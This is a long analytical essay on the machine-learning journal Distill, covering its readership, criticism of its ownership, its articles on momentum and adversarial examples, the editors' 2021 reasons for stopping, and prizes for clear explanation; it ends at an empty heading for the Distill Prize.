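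| Year | Each thread counted once | Thread articles counted separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 3 | 3 |
| 2019 | 8 | 8 |
| 2020 | 7 | 13 |
| 2021 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 43 |

By the first count, output peaked in 2019 and had fallen to three by 2021. By the second, the last two years were the busiest, because authors added seven articles to the existing threads in 2021. Two articles about graph neural networks came out after the editors announced in July 2021 that they were stopping.

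In August 2018, when Distill had 12 papers, its editors reported over a million unique readers and more than 2.9 million views, or roughly 240,000 views per paper. Even if only a small share of those visitors read an article through, they would far outnumber the 100 readers needed to break even in the earlier example. The figures don't measure how much time Distill saved its readers. Greydanus says he often learns as much from one Distill paper as from ten conference papers, but he is an admirer who went on to write for the journal.

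The papers had 23 citations each on average. The editors said this would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a standard index, but they called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very few papers can more easily ensure that most are influential. The comparison is also flawed because the editors took their citations from Google Scholar, which generally counts more sources than the index does, including preprints. The ranking therefore means little, though the average is still impressive for such young papers.

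Some articles had notebooks, web pages where a reader could run and change the code behind a diagram without installing anything. More than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3% of the people who viewed the articles that linked to them, while the rest used only the text and diagrams. The editors were pleased because testing a paper's ideas normally takes a lot of setup, and with a notebook a reader could sometimes run an interesting new experiment in minutes.

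The editors also wondered whether 12 papers was too few and whether they should change their standards. They decided that a small "bespoke" journal was fine, since Distill mainly served the community by making unusual work legitimate and showing what was possible. But a journal that publishes eight articles in a good year can't support many careers. The editors thought their focus on machine learning made the shortage of authors and editors worse, and in 2018 they said they would slowly expand to other subjects if they found suitable editors.

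### Anderson's criticism and the replies

In June 2018 Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, attacked Distill in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, an article on The Scholarly Kitchen, the academic publishing blog he had founded. He was mostly concerned with who owned the journal, who wrote for it and how little management it had, though at least one later summary presents the article as a complaint about hype.

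Olah and Carter had called Distill independent, but Google owned its web domain, and Anderson could find no record that the journal or its named publisher, the "Distill Working Group", was a legal entity. He emailed the editors and a member of the advisory board, but nobody replied. He suspected that Google was avoiding claiming the journal because publishers have legal liabilities that internet platforms don't. His evidence for this motive was circumstantial, and was also consistent with two employees running a journal as a side project. Still, his question about ownership was fair, and the editors could easily have answered it.

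Anderson's authorship figures need some correction. He counted 26 authors for the first ten articles and said that 21 were Google employees and 12 were editors. Distill had only three editors at the time, and he had counted each of them once per article: six times for Olah, five for Carter and once for Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after his article came out. The journal lists 15 different people as authors of those ten articles. Three editors out of 15 authors is a much smaller share than 12 out of 26, but the count by article is worse for Distill, because Olah or Carter was an author of seven of the ten.

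Their share fell afterwards. Olah or Carter was an author of six of the next 20 articles, or 15 of the next 33 if thread articles count separately, which is still a lot for a journal's founders. In Distill (2021), the editors answered that few people had both the interest and the experience to make such articles, so some authors were bound to be editors. They thought the editors' articles benefited readers and said they had held several back to avoid the appearance of corruption. That is a reasonable defense of the articles, but Anderson had asked who judged them, and the use of acting editors answers that question better.

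He also thought the journal had too little organization behind it. Its plan for preserving articles was backups and the Internet Archive, and the editors were only considering a system in which libraries keep copies. He objected that they cited the ISSN as if it gave the journal authority, when getting one is a clerical step. He advised them to separate Distill from Google and add an editorial board and a layer of management. But he found the reviews on GitHub intriguing.

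Some of his other points have held up less well. He saw only one paper in the first months of 2018 and concluded that the journal was losing momentum, but two more appeared by mid-August and eight in 2019. He also doubted that the journal could award its prize fairly when so many of its authors were editors, although Brockman and Karpathy had said at the launch that the prize was open to work published anywhere.

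One commenter pointed out that companies such as IBM and Bell Labs had long published house journals. Anderson replied that those journals carried the company's name. Distill listed each author's employer, so readers could see that most authors worked at Google, but not who owned the journal. Another commenter was trying to help an author with a plagiarism claim against a different technology company's journal, which seemed to have disappeared without leaving contact details. That case supports Anderson's view that dull administrative work matters. Distill's editors provided an address for misconduct complaints and admitted that they were still establishing their policies.

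The editors' August 2018 update covered conflicts of interest and the small editorial team, but not who owned Distill. Olah later moved to OpenAI and Satyanarayan to MIT, so the editors at least no longer all worked for Google.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, dismissed the criticism on his own site. He called The Scholarly Kitchen largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies and said that scholarly publications needed to adapt, because people already took Distill seriously. The readership and citations suggest that machine-learning researchers did. But Olah and Carter also needed to persuade the people who decide on jobs and promotions, and some of them probably expected a journal to have what Anderson found missing.

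## Two Distill publications in detail: momentum and adversarial examples

Distill tried more than one way of making research easier to understand. In *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017), Gabriel Goh explained a method from 1964 whose mathematics was already familiar to specialists. In 2019 the journal invited researchers to test and debate a paper from that May on why image classifiers are so easy to fool.

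### Goh's explanation of momentum

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters *w* to reduce a loss *f*(*w*), a number that measures how wrong its answers are. In gradient descent, the computer works out the gradient ∇*f*, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

*w*ₖ₊₁ = *w*ₖ − α∇*f*(*w*ₖ).

The researcher chooses the step size α for gradient descent. The method is slow when the loss resembles a long, narrow valley, because a step big enough to make progress along the valley also bounces between its walls.

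Momentum, which Boris Polyak published in 1964, adds a short memory *z* of earlier gradients:

*z*ₖ₊₁ = β*z*ₖ + ∇*f*(*w*ₖ)

*w*ₖ₊₁ = *w*ₖ − α*z*ₖ₊₁.

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous movement carries over, and setting β to 0 gives ordinary gradient descent. People often picture momentum as a heavy ball rolling downhill, whose inertia smooths out the bouncing. Goh thinks this picture is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why momentum allows larger steps or why it creates oscillations of its own.

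His explanation starts from a simple case, a quadratic loss, which has the shape of a bowl. The bowl may be steep in some directions and shallow in others, and it has natural axes, the eigenvectors of the matrix that describes its curvature. If one measures the error (the distance left to the bottom) along these axes, the directions stop interfering with each other. Along an axis with curvature λ, the eigenvalue, the loss is ½λ*x*² and its slope is λ*x*. One step of gradient descent therefore changes the error from *x* to

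*x* − αλ*x* = (1 − αλ)*x*,

and after *k* steps the error is (1 − αλ)ᵏ times its starting value. A problem with a million parameters has become a million one-line problems that have only the step size in common.

Gradient descent is slow because all directions share one step size, α. If α is small, 1 − αλ is close to 1 in the shallow directions and the error there hardly shrinks. If αλ is more than 2 in the steepest direction, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. The best step size makes the error shrink equally fast in the steepest and shallowest directions. Each step then multiplies the size of the error in those directions by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ, the condition number, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest.

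With momentum, each direction still evolves independently, but it has a velocity as well as a position, like a weight on a spring. If β is too high, the weight keeps swinging past its resting point, and if β is too low, it returns slowly. For a single direction and a fixed step size, the best β improves the factor from 1 − αλ to 1 − √(αλ), for example from 0.99 to 0.9. Choosing α and β together for the whole bowl gives a factor of (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1).

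One of Goh's diagrams has three directions, with curvatures 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so κ is 100. The table gives the long-run factor by which the size of the error shrinks per step in each direction, with both methods at their best settings.

| Curvature | Gradient descent | Momentum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.818 |
| 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.818 |

At these rates, gradient descent needs about 690 steps to cut the error a millionfold and momentum needs about 69. Goh warns that the best settings guarantee only the fastest long-run rate. Momentum starts more slowly in this example, and from a standstill the error along the steepest direction takes 95 steps to shrink a millionfold, about a seventh of the 690 for gradient descent. With κ = 10,000, the long-run rates would give about 69,000 steps for gradient descent and 690 for momentum.

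### What the diagrams added

On the web page, readers can drag a slider for the step size and see how much of the remaining loss comes from each of the three directions. At most settings the steep direction's share disappears almost immediately while the shallow one's lingers, which is why training often starts well and then stalls. A second version of the diagram adds a slider for β. The formulas give only the best settings, but the sliders also let readers try nearby ones. This is useful because the best step size for gradient descent in this example is 1.98, very close to the limit of 2 where the method fails.

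Distill's editors wrote in 2018 that turning the idea into an interactive diagram had shown the author where his thinking was incomplete. Specifically, momentum "flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways". In gradient descent, each direction shrinks at its own rate. With momentum, every direction that oscillates shrinks by the same factor, √β, however steep it is, so the last column of the table has the same number three times. Goh also calls this surprising, in a footnote. (The footnote gives the factor as 2√β, but that is a slip, since the formulas beside it give √β.)

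This supports Olah and Carter's view that explaining an idea well is a way of thinking about it. But it is a single anecdote from the people who ran the journal, and Goh could have found the same thing with a few lines of algebra. Goh credits Carter with completely redesigning many of the diagrams, and Olah with feedback on everything from the structure to the alignment of the equations.

In the article, the split into separate directions also helps explain why stopping gradient descent early often improves predictions. When someone fits a polynomial to noisy data, gradient descent is slowest in the directions most sensitive to noise, so stopping early keeps most of that noise out of the result.

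Goh also uses an argument from the mathematician Yurii Nesterov to show that, on one very awkward bowl, no method that just adds up past gradients can beat momentum's rate, even with a different step size for each parameter. The parameters form a long chain in which each affects only its neighbors. They all start at zero, and the loss pulls only the first directly towards 1. Each step can move one more parameter away from zero, so after *k* steps everything further along the chain is still at zero. The error that remains there shrinks no faster than momentum's rate. Reformulating the problem to lower κ could still make convergence faster.

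Real neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, and researchers usually estimate the gradient from a small sample of the data. Goh discusses the resulting noise, which momentum can compound, but only with a simplified model. According to Meta AI's 2020 post *a deeper understanding of the role of momentum in non convex optimization*, the best theory until then implied that momentum with noisy gradients was slower than the same method without it, contrary to what people saw in practice. Goh therefore promises a bit more in his title than anyone could deliver in 2017, though the simple case gives practitioners a good idea of what the two settings do.

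An anonymous reviewer found two non-trivial errors in the manuscript, and a reader spotted an off-by-one error in an equation. Slides for a 2022 course at the University of Toronto reuse Goh's picture of position and velocity under momentum.

### An experiment with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph of a dog that looks unchanged to people but that a classifier labels "frog". In the 2019 MIT paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that classifiers make these errors because they have learned real patterns that people can't see. Researchers had tended to treat the errors as aberrations that better models would eliminate.

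In the paper, a feature is any number computed from an image. Suppose the two classes have labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over the images *x* is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst small change to each image. Ears and tails are robust features. The MIT team claimed that ordinary image collections also contain many useful features that are not robust. These are faint patterns that do correlate with a label such as "frog", but that a tiny change can add or remove.

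To test this, the team trained an ordinary classifier, then altered each training image imperceptibly until the classifier assigned it to a wrong class, and labeled the image with that class. They trained a new classifier on only these altered images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. The new training images all look mislabeled to a person, yet the new classifier did far better than chance. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

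| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, although the accuracies are lower. In that version, every dog might get the label "frog". A classifier that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs frogs and do worse than chance on the test. The trained classifier reached 43.7%, so it had learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for normal images.

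The team also built a training set meant to keep only robust features. They altered images to match the internal responses of a classifier trained to resist attacks. A classifier trained on this set in the ordinary way resisted attacks far better than usual, so they concluded that vulnerability depends partly on the data.

### What the commenters found

The debate appeared in Distill on August 6, 2019, three months after the paper. Ferenc Huszár, who discusses papers on his blog, had suggested the format, and Olah and Ludwig Schubert organized it. Some of the six commenters were already working on the results, and the editors approached others for their expertise. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in the introduction to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some commenters spent weeks replicating the results and running new experiments. Goh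 and Preetum Nakkiran were both skeptical at first, but each rebuilt the wrong-label experiment and found that it worked. No attempt to replicate the results failed, and it helped that the MIT team had released its code, models and data.

In a first comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the tiny alterations also carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features. *Discussion and Author Responses*, the MIT team's reply (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), illustrates the problem with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is at first unrelated to them, but the attack makes it slightly higher in images labeled "cat" and slightly lower in those labeled "dog", and a classifier can learn from that difference. With fixed wrong labels, the feature is still about −0.9 for a dog labeled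 "cat", so a classifier that learned from it would give wrong answers.

Goh measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by letting a classifier use only ten features he could prove were robust. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-label set but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-label set, which is below the 10% it would get by guessing. He concluded that people should interpret the random-label result with caution, and that the fixed-label result probably came mostly from non-robust features. He compared the 23.5% with 88%, which is the paper's accuracy on ImageNet. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the leak may explain a larger share of the result than his comparison suggests. He called his estimate a weak lower bound because a more complex set of robust features might detect more leakage.

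In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tested whether all adversarial examples carry useful features. An ordinary attack that alters a dog picture towards "plane" might make it slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such hints, he trained ten more networks on the same task and altered each image so that it fooled the target network while the other ten still classified it correctly. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment with these images.

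| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the wrong labels ("frog" for a dog) | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His attack fooled the target network almost every time but hardly ever worked on another network. A new classifier trained on the altered images learned nothing useful. It mostly learned to call dogs frogs, as a person would from the same training set. So some adversarial examples are bugs in one particular network.

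Nakkiran also constructed a case in which the data contain no fragile features. The task is to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones when 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can do this and withstand very large changes to the pixels. But when he trained a neural network until it had memorized the wrong labels too, a change about one ninetieth as large fooled it on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data.

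The MIT team replied that adversarial examples would remain a problem even if researchers fixed every bug, as long as useful non-robust features exist. They also pointed out that classifiers trained on their fixed-label set relied more on non-robust features than on visible ones. Nakkiran's replication suggests that this depends on the attack. In his table, which covers attacks that limit the change to any single pixel, the ordinary attack produced a classifier that followed the visible features more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. When he limited the total change to the image instead, the classifier followed the non-robust features more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%.

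The paper's definitions also drew criticism. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the paper's definition of useful and non-robust. One example is a measure of how dog-like the ears are plus the greatly magnified brightness of an irrelevant pixel. The team accepted this but said that the fixed-label experiment rules such mixtures out, because the attack would change the pixel and leave the ears alone. The new classifier would then connect dog ears with "frog" and fail on normal images. Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features under it.

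Eric Wallace suggested that the new classifier might just be copying the old one through its labels. He found that a classifier can learn something useful even from another model's mistakes, or from its guesses about unrelated images. The MIT team replied that copying can only help if the old classifier uses features that work on normal images, as they had argued it does. Nakkiran's images are a good test of Wallace's idea because their labels also match the old classifier's answers, but a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful.

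The other two comments were less critical. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer saw the result as one case of a broader problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns and fail when conditions change. Reiichiro Nakano showed that attack-resistant networks are better at redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. In response, the team ran new experiments and found that the early layers of the networks people already used for this task were unusually robust.

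### Which claims survived

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said that adversarial examples can come from useful features, and do when attackers use the standard methods. They said they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they come purely from the dataset. This position is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the revised paper, Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran's counterexample in one footnote, mention Goh's leak in another, and add a remark about the problem with the definition. But they kept the title, and in the introduction they still call vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalize well.

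Some later papers repeat only the stronger version. For example, *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on training robust classifiers faster, attributes vulnerability primarily to non-robust features "rather than to encoding errors" and cites the MIT paper in support.

The main finding has held up well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the wrong-label experiment on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. With an attack like Nakkiran's, these fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. To measure how common each kind of adversarial example is, they trained four extra copies of the target network from different random starts and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' answers. They treated an attack as a bug if it hardly affected the copies.

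The share of attacks counted as bugs depends on how small their effect on the copies has to be, and the study used three cut-offs. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, 23% of successful attacks were bugs by the strictest cut-off and 64% by the most lenient. At 3/255 the shares were 14% and 40%, and at 8/255 even the most lenient cut-off gave only 0.2%. Bugs are therefore common among the weakest attacks, while the strongest nearly always exploit features. The method assumes that separately trained copies learn the same features. If only one network happened to learn a useful pattern, an attack on that pattern would also count as a bug.

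Crawford and colleagues also found that the two weaknesses need different remedies. A training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its parameters reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28% by the most lenient cut-off, and from 23% to 0.5% by the strictest. However, it did not make the features any harder to manipulate.

The same study weakens the evidence from the MIT team's second experiment. Under attacks of size 8/255, a network trained on the supposedly robust images got 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly to resist attacks. Most successful attacks on the first network exploited non-robust features, so the process used to create the images had not removed those features.

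People also still disagree about how useful non-robust features are. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), Ang Li and three colleagues argued in 2023 that these features are shortcuts that help only when a model learns from labels. *Natural Jammers* adds that they can mislead ordinary classifiers even on unaltered photographs. On the other side, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the original claim to medical images. These findings are compatible if the features are predictive within a given set of images and task but unreliable outside it.

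### Explanation and debate as ways of digesting a result

Nobody disputed the mathematics of momentum on a quadratic, so Goh could concentrate on explaining it well, and reviewers could point to his mistakes. In May 2019, nobody was sure what the MIT experiment meant, so it made sense to test the result before polishing an explanation of it. Someone who spent 100 hours that summer on a beautiful explanation of the paper would probably have spread the claim that all adversarial examples are features, which the authors disowned in August.

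The debate leaves readers with more work than Goh's article does, though. To find out what the debate settled, a newcomer has to read the paper, six comments and a long reply. The main page summarizes each comment in a sentence or two, but neither that page nor the revised paper is a new explanation built around the corrected claims. Goh's article uses one notation and follows one line of argument, and readers can change a setting and see what happens.

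The debate was more useful for producing new research. Nakkiran, for example, noticed that the MIT result implies a way to sabotage training data. An attacker could imperceptibly alter correctly labeled training images so that a classifier trained on them gives a chosen wrong answer, such as "bird" for a cat, about 44% of the time.

Conventional review also improved *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, but it left outsiders much less to read. The conference NeurIPS accepted the paper later in 2019, and its overall verdict is a single paragraph that calls the paper very good and urges the authors to make the changes they had promised. Distill published each comment under its author's name and with its own DOI, so the critics also got credit. Crawford and colleagues cite Nakkiran's comment and built part of their method on his attack.

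## Why the editors stopped Distill in 2021

On July 2, 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break and warned that it might become indefinite. They would finish reviewing the papers they had already taken on, and authors could keep adding to the two threads. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement, an editorial called "Distill Hiatus". The editors wrote that they were burnt out and no longer believed in the theory behind the journal. Their August 2018 update shows that they were already overworked by then.

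### Hours of unpaid help

The editors knew from the start that most researchers lacked the design skills for a Distill article, so they helped authors design diagrams, improve their writing and decide how to present the science. In 2018 they estimated that this could take 20 to 80 hours per article. At that rate, the 12 papers they had published by then would have taken 240 to 960 hours, not counting any work on submissions they rejected.

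These totals are rough. Olah or Carter was an author of eight of the 12 papers, so the editors probably spent part of that time writing rather than mentoring. The four papers by other people account for only 80 to 320 hours. Even 960 hours, spread over the two years since the first article, is about ten hours a week for the whole team. That is a lot for two or three people with full-time jobs, but it doesn't seem enough on its own to explain why several volunteers burned out.

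In the 2018 update, the editors called themselves "severely over-capacity" and admitted that some authors had gone through slow, indecisive reviews. They responded by dropping the mentoring policy, so that editors would judge articles without first helping to improve them. They also planned to recruit colleagues and to find ways of helping authors that didn't take tens of hours per article.

The editors continued mentoring authors after they dropped the policy. In 2021 they wrote that feedback and mentorship were still the largest part of what they did, and that each article still needed significant work. Greydanus, whose article came out more than a year after the change, describes working on it with Olah and others from the editorial team.

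The new policy probably had so little effect because the editors had kept their standards, though they don't explain it themselves. Most researchers still couldn't meet those standards alone, so if the editors had stopped helping, they would have had very little to publish. They helped less but did not stop, and as they grew more tired, review became slower. By 2021 they thought their review process had come to resemble a typical journal's, and they were no longer sure it was worth the authors' time.

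The editors had also concluded that a journal is a poor way to match mentors with authors. A mentor helps most early in a project, working with a few people who share the mentor's interests. Distill's editors mentored whoever submitted an article, often after the author had settled its basic structure. Many authors did not know how much work remained.

### Conflicting roles

An editor who had spent weeks supporting an author then had to accept or reject the article. The editors found this hard for both sides, and in 2018 they called such dual roles "paralyzing". Rejecting the article wasted dozens of hours of the editor's own work, and an editor who accepted it could hardly claim to have judged it impartially. Many universities avoid this problem by having someone other than the supervisor examine a thesis. Distill could have divided the work in the same way, but it would have needed to find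 twice as many people in a very small community.

Sometimes an editor contributed so much to an article that the author offered to make them a co-author. The editors thought this would often have been fair, because the editor had put in tens of hours of work. But a co-author can't also judge the paper independently. Even if another editor took over the decision, Distill would have had one more article by an editor, and critics already complained that there were too many. Editors who declined to be co-authors got almost no credit for their work, even though Distill's founders had set out to win credit for people who explain research.

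The complaint about favoritism had also led the editors to hold back several of their own articles. Olah discusses such complaints in a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, and says he had not expected running a journal to become so political. The few people who made interactive articles mostly knew each other, and many were involved with Distill, which he thought looked "incestuous and corrupt" from outside. The same articles would have raised no suspicion on a personal website, so the journal was discouraging some of the people most eager to write for it.

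The editors named conflicting goals and unachievable goals as two of the biggest risk factors for burnout. They often spent 50 hours or more bringing an early submission up to the level they wanted, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. They never settled how much they owed to people who submitted papers, so they constantly felt they were falling short. This may explain the burnout better than the hours alone, since ten hours a week is manageable if people know when they have done enough.

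Several volunteers had burned out, not just one, so the editors inferred that the journal's structure was partly to blame. That is reasonable, but the volunteers also all had demanding research jobs, which may have contributed.

### The theory of academic credit

Carter and Olah launched Distill because they believed that a proper journal would earn authors credit and that this credit would lead to more articles. After four years, the editors rejected both claims.

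The editors no longer thought that publishing in Distill brought authors much credit. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones weren't swayed by a Distill publication. Olah told 80,000 Hours that only a small group of institutions fell in between, where a journal's name might change someone's mind.

The editors had also come to doubt that lack of credit was the main obstacle. They now thought people wrote few such articles because each one required so much effort and an unusual combination of scientific and design skill. Olah said in the interview that a tutorial might take five times as much effort as a typical paper. If a hiring committee counts it as one paper, its author has given up four others. Equal credit would therefore not be enough, and Olah concluded that people write such articles because they feel strongly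 about it.

The penalty depends heavily on that factor of five, which Olah mentioned in passing. If Greydanus's estimate that an article takes about twice as long as a conference paper is more accurate, an author gives up only one other paper, and a widely read article could easily be worth that.

The shortage of skills may be the stronger explanation. Hamidah Oderinwale of the Topos Institute writes that each Distill article needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a specialist in the subject. Olah was unusual in having several of these skills. He told 80,000 Hours that he was neither an exceptional illustrator nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining the two. Universities teach these skills separately, and a journal could do little about that except train authors one at a time, which had worn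 the editors out.

However, if universities rewarded good explanations for 20 years, more students would probably learn to draw and program for the web. Distill's four years were too short to see that happen. Distill also had only about 30 articles, so many hiring committees had probably never seen one on a CV. Many of the authors worked at Google, where academic credit matters less than it does to someone seeking a university post. The journal was therefore a fairly weak test of whether credit would bring in more authors. Oderinwale still thinks incentives matter, and recommends grants, research credits and publication formats that universities recognize. Without them, she expects projects like Distill to attract mainly people outside academia.

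All of this evidence is testimony. The editors didn't publish a log of their hours, the number of submissions they rejected, or how long their reviews took. They also didn't report asking any hiring committees how they had treated a Distill article. The interview isn't independent confirmation, because Olah also helped draft the editorial. The editorial is probably reliable about what exhausted the editors, since they are describing their own experience, but their claims about how institutions behave are closer to an informed impression.

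In 2017, Olah and Carter had called the journal just a start, so the new view is only partly a reversal. In 2021 they gave up the hope that the journal could do much before distillers had training and reliable jobs.

### The case for self-publication

The editors still thought Distill had done a lot of good. Their editorial credits this to mentorship for authors, a web template that many people used for articles published elsewhere, excellent articles by people involved in the journal, and encouragement and a community for authors. The editors thought none of these came from Distill being a journal, and that the journal structure got in the way of some of them.

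The debate about adversarial examples fits this view less well. Olah told 80,000 Hours that Distill had given the editors a little of the credibility they needed to organize unusual projects like this one, and that people spent months writing what were effectively reviews. He could have invited the same people to write on his own website, but fewer of them might have agreed.

The editors now recommended self-publication for most papers, either on a separate website for each article or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv", named after the preprint server that physicists and machine-learning researchers use. Authors can publish this way quickly, in any format, without fitting a journal's scope. Authors from different institutions also didn't need a journal to provide a neutral venue. David Ha and his collaborators had used Distill's template to publish articles on standalone websites that didn't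 belong to any one author or institution.

The editors also compared formal review with informal review, in which authors ask colleagues for comments. In formal review, the authors have the most at stake but little control, while neither the editor nor the busy reviewers have much reason to hurry. In informal review, the authors organize everything themselves and want it done soon. Their colleagues can concentrate on helping because they don't have to decide whether to publish the paper.

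The editors accepted that journals can catch errors, filter out weak papers and give feedback to junior researchers, but they doubted that formal review was an efficient way to do this. Misinformation in a paper about COVID might harm the public, but for every such paper there are thousands that only a handful of specialists will read, the same people journals ask to review them. They suggested concentrating review on important or controversial papers. In the adversarial-examples debate, they had seen reviewers put in vastly more effort when they felt the paper mattered and that others would see their reviewing as a scientific contribution.

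This works best for people who already know experts. Researchers at Google or OpenAI can ask a colleague, but a student at a small university may have nobody suitable to ask. The editors said they wanted to find better ways to support junior researchers but did not propose any. Formal review had also been useful at Distill, where an anonymous reviewer found two serious errors in Goh's momentum article, even though nobody considered the mathematics being checked controversial.

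Self-published articles can also be harder to find. Oderinwale points out that search engines such as Google Scholar tend to favor PDFs in scholarly journals. That matters less to a well-known author, and Olah and his colleagues self-published their next series, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

### Would staff, a wider scope or more time have saved it?

A simpler explanation is that Distill had no paid staff. In its busiest year, it published eight articles, counting each thread once. At 80 hours per article, mentoring would have taken 640 hours, or a little over a third of one person's working year. Two full-time editors could have done that and still had time to handle rejected submissions and train others. One could have mentored an author and the other decided whether to accept the article. Delegating would have been harder for part-time editors, because teaching someone to make good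 diagrams takes longer at first than making them yourself.

But other journals manage without paying their editors. In FQxI's *How to Start Your Own Journal*, the editor-in-chief of the new journal *Philosophy of Physics* says that nobody there is paid. The physics journal *Quantum* has lasted about ten years with volunteers and a publication fee of around $700, which it readily waives, according to a comment on MacKinlay and Riedel's *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026). These journals publish fairly conventional papers, though, and their editors don't have to help authors build interactive diagrams. Volunteers can evidently select and judge papers for years, but Distill's volunteers also did much of the work of a design studio, and pay probably matters more for that.

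MacKinlay and Riedel are now trying a funded model in AI alignment with the Alignment Journal, which they run with philanthropic money, a software lead and a head of operations. The journal expects to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, but not to pay its editors. Its founders write that "the Distill post-mortem is well taken", and they don't currently plan to publish interactive content because they think it would take a lot of effort for a modest benefit. They started with invited papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Even if the journal succeeds, it will only show that money can support good reviewing, not that money could have sustained a journal like Distill.

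Distill's narrow scope probably made its shortage of authors and editors worse, but the 2018 plan to add other disciplines had little effect. Distill's list includes only one article published after that plan that isn't about machine learning or AI, and it is about the design of interactive articles. Expansion would have been slow in any case, because the editors wanted two editors for each new subject and expected each candidate to submit an outstanding article first. They also warned that reviewing articles from outside their own field would be especially difficult and time-consuming. A wider scope might eventually have brought in more editors, but it would also have brought in more authors who needed help.

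The founders' other jobs may have affected the timing. Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, when he left to help start a new AI lab. The editors announced the break seven months later. His move can't have started the trouble, because they were already over capacity in 2018, and in the editorial they thanked people who had helped them with the decision over several years. But starting a company probably left him less time for editorial work such as redesigning other people's diagrams.

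Better funding would probably have kept Distill going for longer by relieving the overwork and some of the role conflicts. But conservative institutions might still have ignored the journal, and the editors would still have been running a journal they no longer believed in.

### Why nobody took over

The editors considered handing Distill to other people but decided against it. They thought much of its value came from its "weird and idiosyncratic vision", and they wanted to preserve the journal as it was rather than dilute it with weaker editing. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill could do harm. People often cited it as a model for machine-learning publishing, so others might copy a level of editing that even a devoted team with few articles couldn't sustain. Someone who could run such a journal better might also hold back because Distill already existed.

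That last worry is a reason to hand the journal over, or at least to close it for good. By calling the break a hiatus and keeping the name, the editors left some doubt about whether another journal could take Distill's place. They did invite others to use the template, which is open source. But Oderinwale found no successor when she wrote in 2025, so Distill's existence was probably not the main thing stopping people from starting one. She blames the difficulty of copying the editors' methods, and recommends reusable templates and diagrams so that authors don't have to start from scratch.

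The one-year break has now lasted more than five years. In 2026 the articles were still online, but Distill was on "indefinite hiatus" and no longer accepting submissions. On the home page, Distill's editors describe it as a scientific journal that operated from 2016 to 2021.

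## Prizes for clear explanation

A prize can reward a good explanation wherever its author published it. The organizers have to judge the entries but don't have to edit them, and editing wore out Distill's volunteers. The organizers of three prizes judged entries in very different ways. The Distill Prize was for outstanding explanations of machine learning. A 2022 student contest asked for clearer versions of papers on AI alignment. The Summer of Math Exposition, which the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown started in 2021, accepts almost anything that teaches some mathematics.

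| | Distill Prize | Student contest | Summer of Math Exposition, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of each prize | About $10,000 | $250 to $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Entries | 59 | 48 | Over 1,200 |
| Judges | A prize committee | Five people working on alignment | The entrants, then a small panel |
| Winners | Apparently none | 17 | 5 |

### The Distill Prize

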